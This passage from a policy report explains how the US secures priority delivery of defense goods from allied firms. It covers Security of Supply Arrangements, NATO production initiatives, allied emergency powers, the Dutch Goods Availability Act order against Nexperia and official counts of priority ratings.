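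Long supply chains make requests harder still. American firms must pass a rating on to their own suppliers, but a Japanese member promises only to put suitable terms in its subcontracts. If the connector factory depended on a ceramic part from Germany, someone might have to make a new request to the German ministry. The US and Japanese ministries partly anticipated this problem and agreed to seek similar arrangements, where appropriate, with other members of the alliances and organizations that both countries belong to.

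### What a firm promises under a code of conduct

In a 2021 article, the Department of Defense called Italy "an exemplar nation" for both its arrangement and its code. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Code of Conduct* is therefore a fair guide to what the department hopes to get from its partners.

An Italian member agrees to do all it reasonably can to give preference to contracts for Pentagon programs. It accepts that an approved contract falls under the code and adds terms to its subcontracts to ensure that suppliers perform. If the Pentagon asks for a new delivery date and is willing to pay the compensation due under the contract, the member must respond promptly. It reports any conflict between Pentagon orders and its other work. The US–Japan arrangement lists the same four duties in the same order, which suggests that both texts follow a common model.

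The code also lets members refuse on broad grounds. Nobody can require an Italian company to suffer a loss without compensation. A member can refuse if early delivery would make it liable to another customer and the American buyer won't cover the damages. It can also refuse if the request would "seriously imperil future client customer relations and/or endanger future business." A company that refuses on any of these grounds can remain a member.

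The exemption for future business could excuse almost any refusal by a busy commercial plant. A robot maker whose connectors arrive late may look for a second supplier, and a single payment from the Pentagon would not make up for the plant's loss of that customer.

The US–Japan arrangement has a similar rule on compensation but no exemption for future business. The difference may have little effect, since Japan's ministry tells firms that all cooperation is voluntary. In a leaflet for companies, *日米間における装備品等の安定供給の相互保障の枠組み*, the ministry says that it will ask only for what is possible and that joining creates no new legal obligation toward the ministry or American companies. A diagram in the leaflet shows that Japanese firms receive a request for voluntary cooperation, while American firms have a duty under the DPAS.

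Governments organize their codes of conduct differently. Italy's ministry signs with individual companies, while Sweden's procurement agency made an agreement with the national defense industry association. The full title of the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration's *Code of Conduct* (2007) refers to "a Swedish Defense Priorities and Allocations System." The name comes from the American system, but the Swedish system doesn't compel companies as the American one does.

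Firms have commercial reasons to join. According to the Japanese leaflet, a member waiting for late American parts may get them sooner if they are for equipment it is building for Japan's forces. The ministry also shares members' details with the US government and major American defense companies, which could lead to new business. Even firms with no American contracts can join. Membership therefore works partly as advertising, and a firm can benefit from this for years without receiving a priority request.

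### What happens if a displaced customer sues?

The robot maker might sue the Japanese connector factory for delivering late. The DPA's liability shield would protect an American factory that had delayed a customer to fill a rated order. But the Japanese factory received only a request, and its government had told it in writing that cooperation was voluntary, so it would struggle to argue that the delay was beyond its control.

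The Italian code addresses this risk by letting a company refuse when it would owe damages that the American buyer won't cover. It offers compensation instead of immunity. This works well when the company can calculate its loss in advance, as with a fixed penalty for late delivery, but less well if the robot maker's assembly line stops and a much larger claim follows two years later.

A careful firm would ask for a written indemnity before moving the order ahead of others. It could also add a clause to its ordinary sales contracts letting it delay deliveries to fill defense requests. It might be better protected if its own government formally ordered the delivery, but that depends on the country's compulsory powers.

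### Assurance without obligation

The Department of War says reciprocal priority systems provide "assurance of timely delivery during peacetime, emergency, and armed conflict," but the Congressional Research Service wrote that SOSAs "confer no legal obligations."

The Service's account is more accurate because neither government can enforce the arrangement against the other. The Pentagon's description is accurate for a partner that has already obtained an American rating, but it overstates what an American buyer can expect abroad, especially during an armed conflict, when a partner would be most likely to put its own forces first.

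Governments have nevertheless kept signing these arrangements. Hasik interviewed former officials, including some who had signed SOSAs, and concluded that the arrangements are mainly valuable as a signal. Legislatures and some firms wanted written confirmation of a lasting relationship. Lower-level officials can also point to the text when they negotiate, even though they can't enforce it.

Hasik adds that the commercial contract may be the part a buyer can enforce. If the connector factory had already agreed to deliver 50 connectors in June, the board plant could hold it to that date under the contract, and the SOSA would encourage Japan's ministry to help. The plant's position is much weaker if the contract sets delivery for September and it now wants the connectors in June. A buyer that expects to need early deliveries in a crisis would do better to pay for that option when it signs the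 contract.

### Which countries have signed?

The Department of War listed 18 SOSA countries plus Canada as of March 2026. Seven of the 18 had a code of conduct on the list, and six also had a list of participating firms.

| Country | Date of arrangement | Code on the US list | Firms on the US list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 2011 | No | No |
| Canada (separate memorandum) | 1998 | No | No |
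| Denmark | 2023 | No | No |
| Estonia | By July 2024 | No | No |
| Finland | 2007 | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | By March 2026 | No | No |
| India | By March 2026 | No | No |
| Israel | By July 2024 | No | No |
| Italy | 2006 | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 2023 | No | No |
| Latvia | By early 2023 | No | No |
| Lithuania | By July 2024 | No | No |
| Netherlands | 1978 | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
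| Singapore | 2023 | No | No |
| South Korea | 2023 | No | No |
| Spain | 2015 | Yes | No |
| Sweden | 2003 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 2017, with an earlier listing by 2008 | Yes | Yes |

Some dates are uncertain because governments added supply terms to older procurement agreements. The Congressional Research Service dates Sweden's SOSA to 1987 and Italy's to 2003. But the Swedish code refers to a security of supply arrangement from June 2003, and the Italian code to one that took effect in August 2006.

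Among the newer partners, Denmark was the twelfth by the International Trade Administration's count, which included Canada and Latvia. South Korea signed in November 2023, according to *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Korea-U.S. Supply Chain Security Arrangement* (Shin, Yang and Seo, 2024). Germany and India appear to be the most recent additions, since Commerce's July 2024 update of the DPAS regulation did not name them.

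The number of partners has grown much faster than the number of codes. The Department of Defense's *Security of Supply* page, archived from 2012, listed six SOSA countries and four codes. In 2021, the Congressional Research Service counted eight countries and still four codes, for Finland, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The three codes added since belong to the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, which were already partners. None of the ten countries that have joined since 2021 has a code on the American list.

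Some of those countries may need more time, but others have had plenty. The Pentagon wrote in 2012 that partners had set up codes or were doing so, and its website still carries the same sentence. Australia, which had no code on the list in 2012, still has none.

The American list also shows neither Japan's code nor any Japanese firms, even though Japan's ministry publishes the code on its own website and invites companies to register. A Pentagon contractor that relied on the list could wrongly conclude that Japan had no code.

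The lists of firms are a poor guide to how much help a country could provide. When Hasik examined them in 2021, Italy's list had 63 companies and dated from January 2016. The British list was undated and had only eight, although British industry has much wider and deeper ties to the United States.

Taiwan is the most important country for AI hardware that has no SOSA with the United States. Hasik recommended considering SOSAs with Mexico, Japan and Taiwan, and only Japan has since signed one. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so an agreement between the two defense ministries would be politically sensitive. The Pentagon can still ask Taiwanese officials or companies for help, but it has no agreed procedure for doing so.

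France, Poland, Switzerland and Turkey also have no Security of Supply Arrangement with the Pentagon. All four have reciprocal defense procurement agreements with it, under which each country exempts the other's firms from certain "buy national" rules. These agreements help a French company compete for a Pentagon contract, but they contain no request that the company fill that contract ahead of its other orders.

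### Does Canada's memorandum have more force?

Canada has no SOSA with the United States because the two countries already had a memorandum on mutual priority support, which works much like one. The current version dates from 1998, and its predecessors go back to 1950. The parties are the US Commerce Department and the Canadian government's purchasing department. Hasik explains that Commerce signed because it managed defense trade at the time, but American buyers who want priority in Canada now go through the Pentagon.

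The memorandum is no more binding between the two governments than a SOSA, but Canada has stronger domestic law to support it. Hasik found that, among the countries that were partners in 2021, only Canada had compulsory powers similar to those in the DPA, including a priorities system for its own defense industry. If the connector factory were in Ontario, the Canadian government could choose to back an American request with a legal order, or it could decline if Canadian forces needed the same connectors.

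## What do NATO and other groups of defense ministries add?

NATO helps its members combine purchases, forecast demand and find weak points in supply chains, but it can't require a factory to fill one ally's order before another's. The company and its government decide each factory's schedule. Six European governments went further in one respect by signing a binding treaty in 2000 that forbids them to hinder the supply of defense goods to each other. However, removing obstacles to delivery doesn't speed up production.

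### What have NATO members promised?

The Strategy for Industry-NATO Cooperation (NATO, 2026), which allied leaders endorsed at their Ankara summit in July, describes the limits of NATO's role. Industrial policy "remains a national prerogative," and governments and companies take part voluntarily. The strategy has no "legal impact" and commits no money directly.

Senior officials from member governments exchange advice and make recommendations through NATO's Defence Industrial Production Board, which dates from December 2023. The Board doesn't direct production. Suppose a Norwegian plant can make 1,000 artillery shells next month, and Norway and Poland each want all of them. The Board could recommend an even split, but only the company or the Norwegian government could carry it out.

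Since 2023, allies have agreed on a series of texts about defense production:

| Text | Who agreed to it | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Production Action Plan, 2023 | National leaders | Combine orders, tackle limits on production, make equipment more compatible |
| Supply chain roadmap, 2024 | Defense ministers | Identify critical materials, share assessments, recommend stockpiles |
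| Industrial Capacity Expansion Pledge, 2024 | National leaders | Share national plans for industry and report on progress every year |
| Updated action plan, 2025 | Defense ministers | Buy jointly, collect production data, reduce obstacles to transfers |
| Strategy for Industry-NATO Cooperation, 2026 | National leaders | Consult companies, share forecasts of demand, rehearse surges in production |
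| Ankara declaration, 2026 | National leaders | Expand manufacturing capacity, work to remove trade barriers |

These are promises by governments and by NATO itself. No company is a party to any of them.

The wording of these documents is often weaker than their titles suggest. In the 2025 update, NATO (2025) "invited" governments to make joint purchasing their preferred method and to let other allies use their framework contracts, which fix prices and terms for later orders. A country that joined another's contract could skip months of negotiation, but it would still have to wait for the factory to fill its order.

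Companies and governments supply production data for the plan "on a voluntary basis," so NATO may not know which factories have spare capacity or have promised the same capacity to several countries.

Allies have made firmer commitments on spending, which could lengthen the queues. In June 2025 they pledged to invest 5 percent of GDP a year in defense, according to NATO. European members and Canada raised their core defense spending by more than $139 billion that year. In NATO's *Ankara Summit Declaration*, leaders announced over $50 billion in new purchases and promised to expand manufacturing capacity, but the declaration has no clause on priority or security of supply. Until the new capacity arrives, the extra orders will compete for the same production lines.

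Under the Ankara strategy, NATO plans a series of tabletop exercises in which participants talk through a sudden rise in demand or a crisis. Companies will help design them. An exercise could reveal that three countries are counting on the same month's output from the same plant, but those countries would still have to agree on whose order would be filled first.

### Buying together

The NATO Support and Procurement Agency (NSPA) buys and maintains equipment for allies and partners that choose to use it. It helps production mainly by combining small orders into large ones.

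Suppose five allies each need 40 missiles from a plant that makes ten a month. Each order is only four months of work, which is too little to justify a second production line. If the allies combine their orders into a single contract for 200 missiles, the plant has 20 months of work. If it opens a second line after a year and doubles its output, it will finish the contract in 16 months, and the customers next in line will also get their missiles sooner.

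Having a NATO agency place the contract doesn't move it to the front of the queue. If the plant already had 300 missiles on order and kept to its original output, the five allies would wait 30 months before their production began, just as a single country would. They would also have to agree on who gets the first deliveries, for example by taking two missiles a month each or letting the country closest to Russia have the first 40. Joint purchasing can prevent a quarrel over priority inside the group, but it doesn't help an ally that stayed out and later needs missiles urgently.

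The NSPA is to buy 700 PAC-2 and 200 PAC-3 missiles for Patriot air-defense systems, according to Defence Online. Since April 2026 it has also been able to contract directly with Ukrainian firms, according to Großwald's *Ukraine joins NSPA's Security Cooperation Support Partnership* (2026).

At the Ankara summit, several allies formed new groups to buy air-defense and strike weapons together. NATO (2026) also announced that the US government and American defense companies had agreed with European firms to produce American weapons in Europe. More production lines would shorten everyone's wait for weapons, but their location affects who controls the output. The Pentagon could place a rated order with a missile plant in the United States but not with one in Germany, and in an emergency the German government might want the missiles for its own forces.

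Buyers can also avoid a queue by going to a different factory. The strategy includes a planned network called the NATO Engine, which will match companies that need production space with factories that have spare room. Nine allies are working on a prototype for a generic 155 mm artillery round, according to NATO (2026). If many plants could make interchangeable shells, a buyer facing a long wait at one could try another. This would not work for a product that only one company makes, such as ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

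Companies need to know about future demand early enough to build for it. Through its members' defense ministries, NATO has given security-cleared firms a classified summary of what those members need, and it plans to release public versions. A company that builds a new production line based on a forecast bears the loss if the orders never come. NATO's 2024 pledge therefore linked industrial growth to "firm orders" as well as long-term investment.

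### Stockpiling materials

A stockpile filled before a shortage lets a factory keep working without displacing another customer. Stockpiling is one aim of the supply chain roadmap that defense ministers endorsed in June 2024. The others are to identify the most important materials, share supply chain assessments, find substitutes and recycling opportunities, and build a network of specialists.

NATO's *Defence-Critical Supply Chain Security Roadmap* (2026) describes the progress so far. In December 2024, NATO published a list of 12 critical raw materials: aluminum, beryllium, cobalt, gallium, germanium, graphite, lithium, manganese, platinum, rare earth elements, titanium and tungsten. Chipmakers use some of these, but the list does not include chips.

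At Ankara, 12 allies signed a memorandum to set up a joint project for buying, storing, transporting and managing stockpiles of raw materials, components and recycled products. The signatories include Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, but not the United States, Germany, France or the United Kingdom.

A reserve of 30 tonnes of tungsten would last six months at a plant that uses five tonnes a month. If six such plants drew on it at once, it would last one month. The participating governments would then have to decide which plants to supply, the same allocation problem a single government faces at home.

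NATO's list doesn't stop a member from keeping a critical material for itself. In the Ankara declaration, allies promised more work on eliminating barriers to defense trade among themselves. Seven weeks later, the US order that reserves tungsten scrap for American buyers took effect.

### How a NATO body can get an American rating

NATO can't give its own agencies priority in a factory, but the US government can. Under the Commerce Department's rules in eCFR's *Special Priorities Assistance*, international organizations such as NATO and the United Nations can apply for priority ratings on purchases in the United States, following the same steps as a partner country. If the NSPA needed circuit boards from an American plant for radars that NATO will operate, NATO would sponsor the request, and the Pentagon would have to endorse it before Commerce could authorize a rating.

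The applicant must show that it needs the boards urgently and has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself. Officials may refuse to help a buyer that actually wants a lower price, an advantage over competitors or a way around the supplier's normal terms.

The Pentagon's endorsement could be hard to get when American forces want the same product. With PAC-3 missiles, for example, the Pentagon would have to decide whether to support a request that competed with its own purchases.

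A different procedure applies to critical infrastructure. If a NATO body needed an American transformer to restore power to a damaged port, it would apply to Commerce for the rating and ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency for a finding that the work promotes US national defense.

If the NATO Support and Procurement Agency needed radar boards from a plant in Finland, it would have to rely on its contract with the company or ask the Finnish government to intervene.

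### Europe's treaty on security of supply

In the late 1990s, European governments expected defense companies to merge across borders. France, for example, might then depend on a Swedish factory for parts that French plants used to make. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom responded with the Framework Agreement of July 2000. The treaty appears in *Declaration of Principles* (2003), part of a collection of documents from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS).

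The agreement is legally binding, unlike a SOSA. Under Article 6, the six governments "shall not hinder the supply" of defense goods and services that firms produce, assemble or support on their territory. They must still follow the agreement's rules on transfers between countries, so the article doesn't abolish export licensing.

A SOSA lets a buyer request earlier delivery, which is closer to what an urgent buyer needs, but the commitment is weaker than Article 6. Suppose the French defense ministry has ordered 50 connectors from a Swedish factory for September. Article 6 bars the Swedish government from obstructing the shipment once the connectors are ready. It doesn't require the factory to make them in June. If the Pentagon had placed the order, it could use its SOSA with Sweden to request a June delivery, but neither Sweden nor the factory would have to agree.

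Governments that want more certainty can negotiate it with companies. Article 4 allows them to write their supply requirements into legally binding agreements or contracts, on "a fair and reasonable basis." For example, France could pay the Swedish factory in advance for the right to bring a delivery forward.

Much of the treaty's chapter on security of supply deals with company restructuring. If a Franco-Italian company wants to close an Italian fuse factory that Spain also relies on, the governments must encourage it to give them advance notice. Once Italy learns of the plan, it must inform the other governments involved, and Spain can raise reasonable objections. The company can still distribute its work as it sees fit, unless it has agreed with a government to keep a key activity in that country. This procedure could give Spain time to find another supplier or stockpile fuses, but it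 can't rearrange the factory's orders.

The treaty covers weapons and other military equipment, including their parts, so a processor for a missile would qualify more easily than an identical one for a commercial data center. Neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor the United States is a member.

The six governments followed the treaty with an implementing arrangement on security of supply in 2003. By 2015 the committee responsible was "dormant," according to the British government's *Letter of Intent* (2015). The six had redrafted the arrangement to take better account of national procurement law and were signing the new version. Their joint work had shifted toward advising the European Defence Agency, founded in 2004, and lobbying the European Commission.

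The treaty still applies even if its committee is dormant, and the war in Ukraine may have revived interest in it since that account was written. But a right to consultation is less useful if officials rarely meet and have little practice using it. By then, the six countries' experts were also helping the Agency and the Commission improve confidence in supplies across the EU. The EU has since moved toward its own legislation, including the defense industry program in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

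### American-led groups beyond NATO

The United States also works on defense production with smaller groups of allies. In 2021, the Congressional Research Service described the National Technology and Industrial Base as a category in American law that covers the industries of the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Service considered this a more exclusive form of cooperation than the SOSAs, but found the relationship between the two unclear. It suggested that Congress define in law how such agreements relate to each other.

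AUKUS, a partnership among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers nuclear-powered submarines and other advanced military technology. The Partnership for Indo-Pacific Industrial Resilience is a broader forum in which the United States and its partners discuss shared production.

The Commerce Department's rules on special priorities assistance refer American companies seeking priority abroad to the SOSAs and to the separate procedure for Canada. They don't mention any of these three groups as a way to obtain it. A submarine builder in Connecticut that needed an Australian valve two months early would therefore ask the Pentagon to use its 2011 arrangement with Australia, even if the submarine were part of AUKUS.

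## Which allied governments can compel their own firms?

Allied governments can usually compel firms during a war or a declared emergency, but only a few, including Canada, have a routine power like the one in the Defense Production Act (DPA) to put one customer's order ahead of another's.

In 2025 the Dutch government used a different kind of law, a 1952 act, to stop Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, from moving its technology and equipment out of Europe. China responded within days by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and some of the company's customers had to halt production.

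These laws matter because a firm can refuse a priority request under a code of conduct. A legal order from the host government would remove that choice and give the firm a stronger defense against claims from customers whose orders it delayed.

To compel a firm to meet an ally's request, the host government needs a law that applies in the circumstances at the time, covers civilian factories, and permits an order that mainly benefits another country.

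### Emergency powers in eight countries

The table lists one important law for each of the countries that matter most for AI hardware and defense goods. Most of these countries also have other emergency laws.

| Country | Law | When it applies | Could it serve an American order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Emergencies Act | Declared international or war emergency | Possibly, if both countries face the emergency |
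| France | Defense Code | Threat to essential national activities, or a need to meet defense commitments | Possibly, to meet a defense commitment |
| Germany | Economic Security Act | State of defense or tension, or a decision by parliament or an alliance | Possibly, after an alliance decision |
| Japan | Self-Defense Forces Act | The government has ordered its forces to repel an attack | Unlikely, because it serves Japan's own forces |
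| Netherlands | Goods Availability Act | A minister considers an order necessary to prepare for an emergency | Uncertain, because it has no rule for ranking orders |
| South Korea | Price Stabilization Act | Shortages or price surges that disrupt daily life or the economy | Unlikely, because it protects supply at home |
| Taiwan | All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | War or imminent war, after an emergency order by the president | Unlikely, because it serves Taiwan's forces and population |
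| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act | An emergency that threatens serious damage in the country | Only as part of the response to that emergency |

All eight laws apply to civilian companies, but they differ from the DPA mainly in when they can be used. An American official can rate an order for aircraft parts in peacetime. The Japanese and Taiwanese laws apply only when the country is under attack or close to it, and its government would then have urgent orders of its own.

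South Korea's law is easier to use in peacetime. The government relied on it during the face mask shortage of 2020 and again in 2021, when the country ran short of urea solution, a fluid that many diesel trucks need. Both times the government directed scarce goods to Koreans. If it used the law to meet a request for more memory chips for the United States, it would be directing goods abroad instead.

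Germany's constitution lets the government use most of its economic emergency powers only after parliament activates them, or after an alliance does so with the government's consent. A NATO decision could therefore help Berlin compel a German factory. Britain's emergency regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and most production schedules are longer than that.

France has a second power that resembles an American rating more closely. A 2023 military planning law lets the government order firms to prioritize defense contracts. But without a SOSA, the Pentagon has no agreed procedure for asking France to use that power on America's behalf.

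Canada remains the best match because of its defense priorities system, but it produces little of the hardware in the AI supply chain. The Netherlands matters more because ASML is based there, and the Dutch law was recently tested.

### What a Dutch minister can order

The Dutch parliament passed the Goods Availability Act in July 1952. The government expected to amend or repeal it soon, when it revised the country's requisition law, but the act is still in force.

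The original text, Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), covers movable and immovable property and intangible assets, so it can apply to a patent as well as a machine. Any minister can give the holder of such goods four kinds of order, with the agreement of the Minister of Economic Affairs:

- to leave the goods, their location or the way they are in use unchanged, unless the minister gives permission
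- to make particular changes to the goods, their location or their use
- not to consume or process the goods without permission
- to maintain the goods properly.

An order can apply to one company or to many, and it binds anyone who later acquires the goods. It can require a company to carry it out outside the Netherlands. If ministers' orders conflict, the defense minister's order for military purposes takes priority, even if it came later. Parliament kept that rule in 1962, when the *Wet van 5 juli 1962* (Staatsblad, 1962) added a power to inspect goods before giving an order.

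The 1952 text set harsher penalties than the DPA. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed faced up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 guilders. The minister could also have the work done at the offender's expense, using the company's equipment, and its staff had to help.

The state compensates holders who suffer losses because of an order. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, a commission decides. The 1952 text has no equivalent of the DPA's protection from lawsuits, so a Dutch factory that delivered late to a customer because of an order might have to pay the customer first and then claim the money from the state.

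In 1952, a minister could act only to keep goods available in case of war, the threat of war or related circumstances. The current wording refers more broadly to preparing for "emergencies." Three members of parliament (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*) asked which emergency had justified the Nexperia order. Economic Affairs Minister Karremans replied that a serious threat to Dutch economic security could count as one, and that the threat only had to be conceivable, not already in sight.

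That reading gives ministers broad freedom. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the act sets no other criteria for using these powers.

### Could the act put an American order first?

Suppose the Pentagon urgently wants 50 connectors from a Dutch factory that has promised all of June's output to a robot maker. If 50 finished connectors are in the warehouse, the minister could keep them from the robot maker by forbidding the factory to move them. The minister might also be able to order the factory to send them elsewhere, because the act covers changes of location.

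If the connectors don't exist yet, the legal argument is harder. Machines are goods too, and the minister can order changes in how a company uses them. A government lawyer could argue that this power includes ordering a company to make the Pentagon's connectors first. But the 1952 act has no rules for ranking customers, setting a price or passing an order down to suppliers, so the minister would have to write them into the order.

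The act's purpose is a bigger obstacle, because it exists to keep goods available, and shipping them to the United States normally makes them less available to the Dutch. An American request would have a better chance if both countries faced the same emergency, for example if Dutch forces depended on the radar that needed the connectors. A private American company seeking an earlier place in ASML's queue would have a much weaker case.

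The older *Wet van 24 juni 1939* (1939) comes closer to allocation. It was meant to allow the efficient distribution of goods in war and other extraordinary circumstances. It, too, was about the needs of the Dutch economy, defense and civilians.

The government also does not want to use the Goods Availability Act often. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) describes the act as an exceptional measure for situations where nothing else is sufficient, and Nexperia as the first case since 1952. Even a sympathetic Dutch minister would probably reserve it for a few very important requests.

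### Why the Netherlands acted against Nexperia

Nexperia makes fairly simple chips for cars, consumer electronics and telecommunications equipment. They are far less advanced than AI processors, but a car maker may be unable to finish a car if it lacks one of them.

Nexperia's factories in Germany and the United Kingdom make most of its silicon wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. The head of Nexperia's Chinese business told Yicai Global that, before the dispute, about 70 percent of shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, in southern China (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*).

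Nexperia was part of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which sold it to Chinese investors in 2017. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought a majority stake in 2019. Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, gave parliament a timeline of what followed. Britain forced Nexperia to sell a wafer factory in Newport, and Germany excluded the company from subsidies. In late 2023, Nexperia approached the Dutch economics ministry to discuss how it could ease security concerns.

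A new US rule added to the pressure, as it was about to extend trade restrictions to Nexperia and other companies at least half owned by certain listed firms. Taylor Wessing reports that Nexperia had promised the Dutch government that it would change how it was run, but did not.

On September 18, 2025, the ministry received the first reports that money, technology and intellectual property were leaving Nexperia for a foreign company controlled by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. According to Karremans, there were also advanced plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and research sites once enough of these assets had moved. On September 25 he decided in principle to act, and on September 30 he issued the order.

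For one year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff without permission from the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). On the same day, the minister appointed the ministry's economic security inspectors to supervise orders under the Goods Availability Act, according to the Staatscourant's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025).

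The order did not prioritize any customer's chips, and the government did not take over the company. In a letter of November 19, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), the minister stressed that ordinary production and exports could and must continue at all of the company's factories worldwide.

The day after the order, several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist business court in Amsterdam, to investigate the company. The court suspended Zhang almost at once. After a hearing on October 6 and 7, it confirmed the suspension, appointed a director with a casting vote, and put all but one of the company's shares under an administrator's control.

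The court's preliminary view was that there were good grounds to doubt that Zhang was running Nexperia properly, partly because Nexperia had placed very large wafer orders with WSS, a struggling Chinese company in which he had a stake. The minister's account of a planned move out of Europe rests partly on confidential information, so his case is stronger because a court also found serious problems. The two proceedings were legally separate, although the government took part in the court case and supported the directors.

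### How China responded

On October 4, four days after the order, China imposed an export control specifically on Nexperia, requiring a license to export chips from the company's Chinese sites. Nobody was sure how the licensing would work, and applications took a long time. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept delivering, but most shipments had come from Dongguan, in China. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production.

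The government had kept its order confidential. It became public on October 12, after Wingtech decided to disclose the dispute.

Karremans had foreseen that China might object and informed Beijing almost immediately, insisting that the order was not directed at China, but this did not prevent China's response. The shortages eased only after the United States and China announced on November 1 that they had agreed on a way to resume the exports. The Netherlands welcomed the deal but had not negotiated it.

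China then began allowing some exports, and on November 19 Karremans suspended the order, 50 days after issuing it. He said he did so because chips were moving again, the suspension would help the talks with China, and Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had worried him. The court's measures also remained in place. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. According to Taylor Wessing, deliveries had only partly resumed by mid-December.

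Whether the order was worth it is disputed. In a written exchange (Oualhadj and Karremans 2025, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*), a member of parliament asked how a law meant to protect supply had created new weaknesses in the short term. The minister answered that Europe would otherwise have lost its last capacity to make this type of chip and would have depended on Asia for every stage, whereas now each side needs the other. That is a reasonable argument, but it sets a hypothetical loss against actual production stoppages.

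Under the act, an order binds the Dutch head office, which is supposed to use its control over foreign subsidiaries to carry out the minister's wishes. Karremans told parliament that this could protect equipment outside the EU, but that the cooperation of Nexperia's board was very important. The arrangement can fail if a subsidiary stops obeying its head office, especially if the government of the country where it operates supports it.

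An American priority order could face the same problem. If Dutch officials ordered a company to fill the Pentagon's orders first, they could probably enforce this at its Dutch factory. If the product then had to go to another country for packaging, that country's government could delay or keep it. The United States would need help from every government along the route, including any it regards as a rival.

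### Where the dispute stands

The Dutch order's original one-year term has passed, and the dispute over Nexperia, which diplomacy has not settled, has moved mainly to the courts. In July 2026, the Chinese and Dutch governments agreed to create favorable conditions for the companies to resolve their differences through talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026).

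Nexperia's European and Chinese businesses have each found ways to manage without the other. The European business reported strong results over the summer, according to *Nexperia herstelt goed ondanks conflict met China* (Monterie, 2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and using outside manufacturers. The Chinese business began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025, and the Dongguan plant was operating again by September 2026.

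The result is awkward for the Dutch government. Karremans had defended the order as a way to preserve mutual dependence, with wafers from Europe and packaging in Asia. That dependence shrinks as each half replaces the other. Europe has kept its factories, but China has less reason to worry about losing access to them.

The two sides are also suing each other. A court in Dongguan froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. It accuses them of setting up a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026).

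On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, including its plans for new capacity and partnerships. Wingtech must also withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan. In one, it had demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Most breaches carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to a total of €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which drew on Wingtech's filings.

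The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed to run Nexperia could look for investors. Wingtech says these officials proposed a structure called "Two Circles," in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest, and it calls this expropriation. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to divide Nexperia, but they say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated and are under Wingtech's control.

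Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

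## What have these arrangements delivered so far?

American officials regularly use priority ratings to help allied governments buy from US factories. The Commerce Department took 40 official actions under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) in fiscal year 2023, and 24 of them were ratings for Canada, other foreign partners or NATO.

There is much less evidence that the arrangements have helped the Pentagon get supplies from foreign firms. The main official reports on the Defense Production Act (DPA) don't count the Pentagon's requests under its Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs) or give any example of a foreign firm delivering earlier because of such a request. This makes it hard to test the Department of War's claim that the arrangements provide "assurance of timely delivery" in peace and war.

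### What the official counts measure

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compiled the fullest count of American ratings. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, published in June 2025, covers fiscal years 2018 to 2024:

| Department | Ratings in seven years | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | About 2.1 million | Military purchases |
| Energy | 412,204 | Missile programs of its nuclear weapons agency |
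| Homeland Security | 1,536 | Disaster recovery, in nearly half of cases |
| Health and Human Services | 82 | Health supplies |
| Commerce | 13 | Not given |

The Pentagon's figure of 2.1 million is a rough estimate based on the number of contracts it signed, because it puts a rating on all its procurement contracts. The figure therefore mainly reflects how often the Pentagon bought something. It averages about 300,000 a year, the same figure Commerce published for 2022 and 2023. In its November 2024 training guide, Commerce gave 400,000 without explaining the difference.

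Emergency management officials told GAO that agencies generally know when they have placed a rating, but not whether the company had to delay another customer. If a plant can make 100 circuit boards a month and has orders for 70, a rated order for 20 more delays no one. If the plant were fully booked, the same order would push 20 commercial boards into the next month, but it would still add only one rating to the total.

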